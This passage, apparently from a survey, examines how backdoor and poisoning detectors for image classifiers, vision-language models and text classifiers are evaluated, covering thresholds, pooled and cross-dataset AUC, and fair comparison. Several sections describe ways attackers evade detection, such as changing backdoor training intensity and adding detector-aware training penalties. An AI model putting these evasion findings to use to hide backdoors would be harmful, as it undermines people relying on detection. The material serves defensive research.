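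Weak detectors gain more from having the threshold chosen on the test models. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, random scores would average 59% accuracy at the best threshold, not 50%. A competing method, MIA, reached 58.3% against one attack on COCO, using a threshold that flagged 12 of the 18 clean models. With the threshold set at the highest clean score, so that no clean model was flagged, it would have caught at most three of the 18 backdoored models.

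MIA also shows why the direction of the score must be chosen before testing. Its AUC was 0.00 on both datasets against an attack that fills pictures with imaginary objects, and reversing the score's sign would have made that result nearly perfect.

DistScan's mean AUC fell from 0.97 in the main test to 0.87 in 18 further settings with other attacks and two more architectures. Because AUC measures performance across all thresholds, choosing a better threshold could not have prevented this drop.

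### Using one threshold for every attack

Liu and colleagues tried a single fixed threshold in 2023 with their detector, TeCo. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image, such as added noise, and increases the severity of each in five steps. For each kind, it records the step at which the model's prediction changes. This step tends to be about the same across corruptions for a clean image, but varies much more for an image with a trigger. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded steps, so a high score suggests a trigger.

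The paper first reports the best F1 score over all thresholds, which is an oracle result. It then reports accuracy with the threshold fixed at 1 for every attack, dataset and model. The two measures appear comparable, since F1 and accuracy are identical where the paper lists both. The table gives averages over the attacks for the convolutional networks.

| Dataset | AUC | Best F1 (oracle threshold) | Accuracy (threshold of 1) |
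|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.852 |
| GTSRB | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.969 | 0.966 | 0.650 |
| ImageNet200 | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.761 |

The two datasets with the highest AUCs had the lowest accuracies at the fixed threshold. Accuracy averaged about 0.79 across all the models. Typical scores for clean images probably differ between datasets, and a threshold set on clean images from each dataset could correct for that. TeCo does not do this because Liu and colleagues wanted a detector that needs no clean data.

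*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had more success applying a threshold from one attack to others. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by using their tendency to hallucinate, or describe things that are not there. It adds noise to 100 clean images and adjusts the model's word choices to encourage hallucinations. A clean model hallucinates a variety of words, whereas a backdoored one repeatedly produces the attacker's target word. In one example, a model with the target "dog" described a skier as a dog with no trigger present. The score is the share of the most common hallucinated word minus the share of the second most common.

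Guo, Qin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of LLaVA-NeXT models, some clean and some backdoored with BadNet, an attack that uses a visible patch. They then kept this threshold, 0.023, fixed and applied it to six attacks on three vision-language models, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies for each combination of attack and model.

They also repeated the calibration on LLaVA-NeXT with each of the other attacks. Each entry below is the accuracy in per cent.

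| Attack used for calibration | BadNet | Vl-trojan | Color backdoor | VLOOD | BadToken | MTAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.9 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| Vl-trojan | 97.9 | 97.9 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Color backdoor | 97.9 | 97.9 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| VLOOD | 97.9 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| BadToken | 97.9 | 97.9 | 85.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
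| MTAttack | 97.9 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

Changing the attack used for calibration altered the result by at most two models out of 48. Changing the attack being detected made a larger difference. The calibrated thresholds were close together, from 0.018 to 0.027 across all attacks and models. One likely reason is that when a score separates clean from backdoored models well, the most accurate threshold lies near the top of the clean scores, whichever attack supplies the backdoored models. If so, a threshold set from clean models alone might work about as well.

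At a threshold of 0.023, HalluProbe wrongly flagged five of the 72 clean models, or 7%. Its worst result was against Color backdoor on LLaVA-NeXT, where it caught 19 of 24 backdoored models. The lowest of several small-sample results tends to underestimate the true detection rate. If the true TPR were 92% for all six attacks, the average on LLaVA-NeXT, the lowest of the six results would still be 19 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

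Guo, Qin and colleagues also adapted five older methods to judge whole models and calibrated each on BadNet. The next table shows the results on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model not used for calibration.

| Method | BadNet models caught | Mean TPR, other five attacks | Worst of the other five | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 23 of 24 | 61% | 7 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Neural Cleanse | 24 of 24 | 38% | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
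| BYE | 23 of 24 | 73% | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| TCAP | 23 of 24 | 47% | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| ToT | 23 of 24 | 76% | 15 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| HalluProbe | 24 of 24 | 96% | 21 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

A test on BadNet alone could not have distinguished these methods. TCAP, which looks for unusual patterns in how a model divides its attention, flagged a smaller share of the BadToken models than of the clean ones. Small samples cannot explain a fall from 23 to 1. HalluProbe's developers ran the comparison and adapted the competing methods themselves, so others might get better results from those methods.

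The six attacks differ in their triggers and training, but in the main tests they all make the model replace "person" with "dog". HalluProbe performed similarly with five other pairs of words. Guo, Qin and colleagues did not test it on clean-label attacks and only suggest that stronger hallucinations might help with them. The results therefore support using the threshold on other attacks that replace one word with another, but do not show whether it works for a backdoor with a different purpose.

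### The same backdoor, trained differently

An attacker can make a familiar backdoor hard to detect by changing how intensively the model learns it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that classify hate speech (the HSOL dataset) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They used a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and trained each backdoor in three ways.

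| Training | Training data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, search for text that, when added to clean inputs, makes the model misclassify them. The third is a meta classifier based on the winning entry in a detection competition. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), it was trained on 100 models trained with settings from the usual range, half of them backdoored. The classifier summarises each layer of a model by simple statistics of its weights, such as the average and the maximum. The table gives each detector's TPR on RoBERTa-Base, averaged over the three triggers.

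| Dataset | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| HSOL | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| HSOL | Meta classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| SST-2 | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| SST-2 | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| SST-2 | Meta classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, so neither hides it reliably. For example, PICCOLO detected 5% of the moderately trained SST-2 models with a word trigger but 93% of the aggressively trained ones. The results on three other language models followed a similar pattern.

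Yan and colleagues explain each kind of failure differently. With aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar texts, so the search has little to guide it. With conservative training, the search can get close to the trigger, but the trigger is less effective, so the detector may not recognise it as a backdoor.

The meta classifier's failure on HSOL is more surprising, because aggressive training moved the models' weights further from those of clean models than moderate training did, yet it classified all the aggressively trained models as clean. The classifier had learned a boundary between clean models and one kind of backdoored model, and the new models lay outside both groups. A detector that measured only the distance from clean models might have flagged them, but it would probably also have flagged clean models with unusual training. Adding aggressively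 trained models to the training set, as Yan and colleagues suggest, could fix this failure, but those attacks would then no longer be unseen.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports a similar effect of lower poisoning rates on image detectors. UNICORN's accuracy in detecting the visible-patch attack was 95% with 5% of the data poisoned and 54% with 0.1% poisoned. For another detector, BTI-DBF, the figures were 100% and 72%. The higher figures come from the detectors' original papers, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

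### An attacker who knows the detector

To test TeCo against an informed attacker, Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the model to respond to corruption the same way whether or not an image contained a trigger. Their results on CIFAR-10 depended on the attack. For the visible patch, the strongest penalty cut TeCo's AUC from 0.91 to 0.58, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 51%, which any user would notice. For SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image, the weakest penalty was enough to evade TeCo.

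| SSBA attack on CIFAR-10 | TeCo's AUC | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Adapted to TeCo | 0.59 | 89.8% | 91.7% |

This adaptive attack lost little performance, although Liu and colleagues emphasise that such attacks sacrifice performance. It was much less effective on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUC stayed at about 0.91.

The detector that does best in ordinary tests may also be the easiest to evade. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gave an attacker the defender's scoring code and let them choose which labels to change. The scores based on class averages, which had done best against the ordinary attack, were the first to fail. This attacker could not redesign the attack, so a more capable attacker might defeat other scores too.

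### What published tests cover

Most published evaluations include few of these changes. Abad and colleagues found that the defence papers in their review typically tested one to five attacks and used three datasets. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the larger and more varied ImageNet-1K. The triggers were usually visible, and only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden. About 58% of the papers considered an informed attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), although the review's introduction describes tests against such attackers as almost non-existent.

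The shortage of clean-label tests can hide detectors' failures. Abad and colleagues ran three detectors of backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful visible-patch attacks on several architectures but missed successful attacks made with Narcissus, a clean-label method.

The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021. Anyone who designs a detector today already knows how those attacks behave, so keeping them out of the calibration data does not make them fully unseen. An attack published after the detector was finished would be a better test.

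## Can results from different datasets be compared?

Comparing a detector's AUC on one dataset with an AUC on another is not very informative, because the images, the model and the attack usually differ. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, measured almost the same AUC (0.56 and 0.57) for an attack that worked 69% of the time on one dataset and 3% of the time on another. It is safer to compare two detectors on the same models and poisoned samples, then repeat the comparison on other datasets.

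### What makes detection easier or harder

Many detectors look for unusual members of a class. They do worse when clean members already vary a lot or resemble another class, as dogs resemble cats more than trucks resemble deer. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* tested backdoors triggered by unrelated natural images, with no added pattern. It used the same network design and detector on every dataset, and the backdoors worked 90–96% of the time. Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. It was only 0.57 on Imagewoof, which contains ten breeds of dog, and 0.07 on the face collection VGGFace2.

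Variety within a class does not harm every detector. Guo and colleagues tested their detector, CCA-UD, on photographs of 12 people, where even clean classes split into several clusters. Its AUC stayed close to 1 because it does not depend on a clean class forming a single cluster.

The number of classes affects how much of the target class is poisoned at a given poisoning rate. Suppose an attacker relabels a share $p$ of the dataset as the target class, which originally held a share $q$. Poison then makes up $p/(p+q)$ of that class. Tamang used the same attack, network and detectors on CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, where the target class held about a quarter of the images.

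| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | about 28% | 100% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.963 |

At the same poisoning rate, the AUCs differ by 0.45. When the poisoned shares of the target class are similar, they differ by 0.03.

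More classes can also mean more false alarms. A detector that picks the most suspicious ordered pair of classes has 90 pairs to consider with ten classes and 39,800 with 200, so it must correct for the number of pairs. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), which looks for backdoors in a model's weights, suggests that the 200 classes of TinyImageNet also make a backdoor easier to plant by fine-tuning. Across 780 backdoored models, the paper's individual measures varied in usefulness with both the dataset and the network design.

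Most detection scores come from the model, so its accuracy affects them, but low accuracy could make detection harder or easier. An inaccurate model may produce noisy scores for clean images. It may also make STRIP's task easier, since it is less likely to stay confident on blended clean images. In Tamang's tests, accuracy on clean X-rays averaged 86.6% without poison and 75.6% at the 10% poisoning rate. Detection AUC was near-perfect at that rate, but a user might have noticed the attack anyway from the drop in accuracy.

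A stronger trigger or a higher poisoning rate usually makes an attack more reliable, but not always easier to detect. Huang and colleagues measured how isolated an image is from its 16 nearest neighbours. As the poisoning rate rises, more of a poisoned image's neighbours are poisoned too, so it looks less isolated unless the defender examines a larger neighbourhood. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) varied the rate from 1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and found that activation clustering and spectral signatures were quite sensitive to it. STRIP was less sensitive, probably because it scores each input separately.

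Detection difficulty also depends on which images the trigger works on. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* found that, at similar poisoning rates, backdoors that work on only one or a few source classes were consistently harder to detect than those that work on all classes.

### Detectability at equal attack success

Lukas and Kerschbaum studied how detectability changes as an attack becomes more effective. They stamped a picture of an apple, covering less than 1% of the image, on a chosen number of training images and labelled these as the target class. They then measured how often the trigger worked and the AUC for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

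The detector first repairs a copy of the suspect model using trusted images. For each class, it then searches for a patch that makes the suspect model predict that class while the repaired copy still predicts the correct one. The class with the most effective patch determines the model's score.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
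| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.33% | 93% | 0.96 |

The first and third rows have similar poisoning rates and AUCs, but this doesn't show that the attack is equally hard to detect on both datasets, because the ImageNet attack hardly worked and the detector had little to find. An attacker who wanted a reliable backdoor on ImageNet would need far more poison, which would make the model much easier to detect. The second and fourth rows are a better comparison. The ImageNet attack was slightly less successful, yet its AUC was 0.16 higher. Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that, at equal effectiveness, the same attacks are substantially easier to detect on ImageNet.

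The experiment does not establish that the images cause the difference. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch but planted the ImageNet backdoors by fine-tuning already trained models, because training from scratch would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that poisoning large models from scratch might give different results. They also trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each amount of poison but only three ImageNet models, and repeated the experiment three times. If each ImageNet test compared three backdoored models with three clean ones, its AUC came from nine pairs, and one pair could change it by 0.11.

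Their tests of six attacks give mixed support for the conclusion. The AUC was higher on ImageNet for four of them, including three that were less successful there than on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, ImageNet | AUC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| A-Blend | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| A-Patch | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
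| Refool (reflections) | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| Adv (adversarial pattern) | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
| WaNet (warping) | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

The results for A-Blend and A-Patch are strong evidence for the conclusion, because lower attack success would normally make detection harder. Refool was much more successful on ImageNet, which could explain its higher AUC. Adv's low AUC on ImageNet could likewise be due to its lower success.

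Matching attacks by success rate can also change how they compare on a single dataset. On CIFAR-10, the apple patch worked 69% of the time with five relabelled images, while a clean-label version needed 750 images to work 60% of the time. The detector's AUC was 0.56 for the relabelled version and 0.81 for the clean-label one. The clean-label images might be harder for people to spot in the training data, but this detector was better at identifying the resulting model.

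### One detector with AUCs of 0.991 and 0.519

Guo and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.991 for Beatrix against one attack on MNIST digits and 0.519 against an attack on images of clothing. We can use the results for the other MNIST attacks and detectors to check whether the clothing images explain the lower score.

| Detector | MNIST: small square, wrong labels | MNIST: brightness ramp, wrong labels | MNIST: small square, correct labels | Clothing: brightness ramp, correct labels |
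|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.900 |
| Cluster Impurity | 0.964 | 0.178 | 0.488 | 0.106 |
| Beatrix | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 0.519 |
| CCA-UD | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The images, trigger and labels all changed between the first and last columns. The network also changed from a small four-layer design to AlexNet, and the number of internal features the detectors examine rose from 128 to 9,216. The clothing attack also used a brightness ramp more than six times as strong as the one on MNIST.

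In the MNIST columns, using correct labels barely affected Beatrix, and switching to the ramp lowered its AUC only to 0.908, so neither change alone explains a fall to 0.519. But Guo and colleagues did not test a ramp with correct labels on MNIST, and the two together might lower the AUC further.

They attribute Beatrix's failure to the number of features. Beatrix compares examples using products of their features, and these comparisons become less informative when there are thousands of features. This is plausible, but testing it would require changing the number of features while keeping the images and the attack the same. CCA-UD detected the clothing attack with an AUC of 0.997, so Beatrix did not fail because the attack left no detectable trace.

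Activation clustering has a higher average on clothing than on MNIST, but the two averages cover different poisoning rates. The MNIST tests with wrong labels include a rate of 55% of the target class, at which the method ranks poison below clean data, while the highest rate listed for clothing is 45%. Over the five rates that appear in both sets of results, from 9.6% to 35.9%, the order reverses, and activation clustering averages 0.941 against the small square with wrong labels and 0.891 on clothing. Against the small square with correct labels, it averages 0.764, so whether clothing looks easier or harder than MNIST depends on which MNIST attack is used. The difference in rates does not explain Beatrix's failure on clothing, where it averages 0.500 over the same five rates, compared with 1.000 against the small square with wrong labels.

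### Pooled and averaged AUC

A researcher with results from several datasets can average the separate AUCs or pool all the cases and calculate one AUC. Pooling can lower the AUC even when the detector separates clean from poisoned cases perfectly within each dataset. Suppose the clean cases in dataset A score 1 and 2 and the poisoned ones 3 and 4, while in dataset B the clean cases score 5 and 6 and the poisoned ones 7 and 8. Each dataset has an AUC of 1.0. Pooling gives 16 pairs of one clean and one poisoned case. In four of them, a poisoned case from A scores lower than a clean case from B, so the pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75.

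Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose a detector gives every case in dataset A a score of 1 and every case in dataset B a score of 2. All scores within each dataset are tied, so each AUC is 0.5. If B contains nine of the ten poisoned cases and one of the ten clean ones, and A contains the rest, the poisoned case scores higher in 81 of the 100 poisoned-clean pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUC is $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$, even though the detector only distinguishes the datasets. This can happen in practice if researchers collect most of their clean cases from one source and most of their poisoned cases from another.

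Both results follow from a general formula. If dataset $i$ holds a share $c_i$ of all clean cases and dataset $j$ holds a share $p_j$ of all poisoned cases, then

$$\text{pooled AUC} = \sum_{i,j} c_i\, p_j\, \text{AUC}(C_i, P_j),$$

where $\text{AUC}(C_i, P_j)$ compares the clean cases of dataset $i$ with the poisoned cases of dataset $j$. In the first example, every weight is 1/4 and the four AUCs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. In the second, the comparison between clean cases from A and poisoned cases from B has a weight of 0.81. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced these cross-group AUCs to study whether risk scores rank some groups of people less accurately than others. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the formula for two groups of patients.

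The average of the separate AUCs is 1.0 in the first example and 0.5 in the second, which correctly reflects the ranking within each dataset. However, the average does not show that no single threshold works for both datasets in the first example. Flagging scores above 6 misses half the poisoned cases, and flagging scores above 2 also flags every clean case in B.

An average over several datasets can be distorted if some of them are related, because it counts almost the same test more than once. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026), on identifying faked videos, groups datasets into families, such as the successive versions of one collection, and gives each family equal weight. It also holds out whole families in testing, because a detector trained on one version has an advantage on the next. For one of its combined detectors, the AUC was 0.946 when averaged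 by family and 0.928 when weighted by number of videos.

### Cross-AUC

Research on deepfakes has produced more explicit tests of whether scores mean the same thing on different datasets. Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, propose a metric called Cross-AUC. It compares the real images of one dataset with the fake images of another and averages over all such pairs. With clean and poisoned cases in place of real and fake ones, the formula for $K$ datasets is

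$$\text{Cross-AUC} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \text{AUC}(C_i, P_j).$$

The first pooling example has two such pairs, with AUCs of 1 and 0, so its Cross-AUC is 0.5.

Luo and colleagues tested ten detectors on five datasets, which gives 20 pairs. The table shows three of the detectors.

| Detector | Mean ordinary AUC | Mean Cross-AUC | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.623 |
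| Forensics Adapter | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.665 |
| SFAM (their own) | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.747 |

The paper describes substantial drops under the new metric, but the two means differ by at most 0.010 for nine of the ten detectors. The drop appears in the pair with the lowest AUC. If one dataset's scores are all higher than another's, the comparison becomes easier in one direction and harder in the other, and much of the effect cancels in the mean. For example, Forensics Adapter had an AUC of 0.980 in one direction and 0.665 in the other for Celeb-DF-v1 and DFDCP. The lowest AUC, or the full table of pairs, is therefore more useful than the mean.

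*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Cross-AUC" for a different metric. It combines the mean AUC with the Wasserstein distance between the scores of real and fake cases, which is the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike AUC, this distance depends on the scale of the scores. The metric is therefore suitable for detectors that all output probabilities, but it would not allow a direct comparison between an entropy score and a distance in feature space. Anyone reporting "Cross-AUC" needs to state which version they used.

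*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) tests each synthetic voice generator against several collections of genuine speech and reports a separate error rate for each collection, because one pooled rate can overstate a detector's performance. A test of poisoning detectors could similarly run each attack against several clean datasets.

These metrics matter most when one threshold has to work on every dataset. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of a detector that scores every fake 0.9 and every real image 0.8. Its AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every image. *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) reports a milder case in a deepfake detector tested on a new dataset. The AUC stayed above chance, but accuracy at the old threshold of 0.5 fell severely.

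If the defender knows which source each case comes from and has clean data for each source, recalibration can correct the shift. For example, the defender can replace each score with the fraction of clean scores from the same source that fall below it. This corrects the pooled AUC from 0.75 to 1.0 in the first pooling example and from 0.90 to 0.5 in the second.

### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison of detectors across several datasets can avoid most of these problems if the researchers follow five rules.

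1. Give every detector the same trained models, poisoned samples and clean samples.
2. On each dataset, use just enough poison to reach a chosen rate of attack success. Report the number of poisoned examples and their share of the target class.
3. Recalibrate every threshold on clean data from that dataset by the same rule, such as a target FPR of 1%, and measure the resulting FPR on new clean data.
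4. Calculate the difference between detectors within each dataset before averaging.
5. Report failed attacks separately.

To match attack success across datasets, researchers need to limit the amount of poison as well as set a minimum success rate. *SCALE-UP* (2023) used enough poison for every attack to work at least 98% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. That ensures there is a working attack to detect, but an attack with many times more poison than necessary would also meet the 98% minimum. For attacks that never become reliable, researchers can plot detection against attack success, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did.

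A difference in results between two datasets can have many causes. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, for example, researchers could train models on 10, 50 and 200 classes of the same dataset, with the same number of images per class.

The same calibration rule can work for one detector and fail for another, so readers need to see both outcomes. On MNIST, Guo and colleagues' target FPR of 5% gave poor thresholds for activation clustering and Cluster Impurity, so they report only AUCs for these two methods on the other datasets. Those AUCs measure how well the methods ranked the data, but a defender would still have had no usable threshold.

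The difference between the two detectors' AUCs on a dataset is easier to interpret than the AUCs themselves, because both detectors were tested on the same images, models and attack. The next table uses Guo and colleagues' AUCs for the small square with wrong labels on MNIST and for their attacks on traffic signs and clothing.

| Difference in AUC | MNIST | Traffic signs | Clothing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
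| CCA-UD minus Beatrix | +0.003 | +0.028 | +0.478 | +0.170 |
| Activation clustering minus Cluster Impurity | −0.236 | −0.061 | +0.794 | +0.166 |

The means are almost equal, but CCA-UD did better than Beatrix on all three datasets, whereas activation clustering did worse than Cluster Impurity on two of them. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets, however many images each contains. The defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed typically used three datasets.

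Evaluations should treat failed attacks separately because missing a trigger that does not work causes no harm. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) presents a detector for inputs to pretrained image models. In a test against an attack called Drupe, the trigger worked on 89.5% of the poisoned inputs that the detector caught, but on fewer than half of those it missed. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 triggered inputs and the trigger works on only eight of the 20 it misses. The TPR is 80%, but only 8% of the triggered inputs both escape detection and change the model's answer.

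Leaving out failed attacks altogether creates a different problem, because the classes that are easiest to attack may not be typical of the rest. Guo and colleagues counted an attack only if it worked more than 90% of the time. On the clothing dataset, that left three to five of the ten possible target classes at each poisoning rate.
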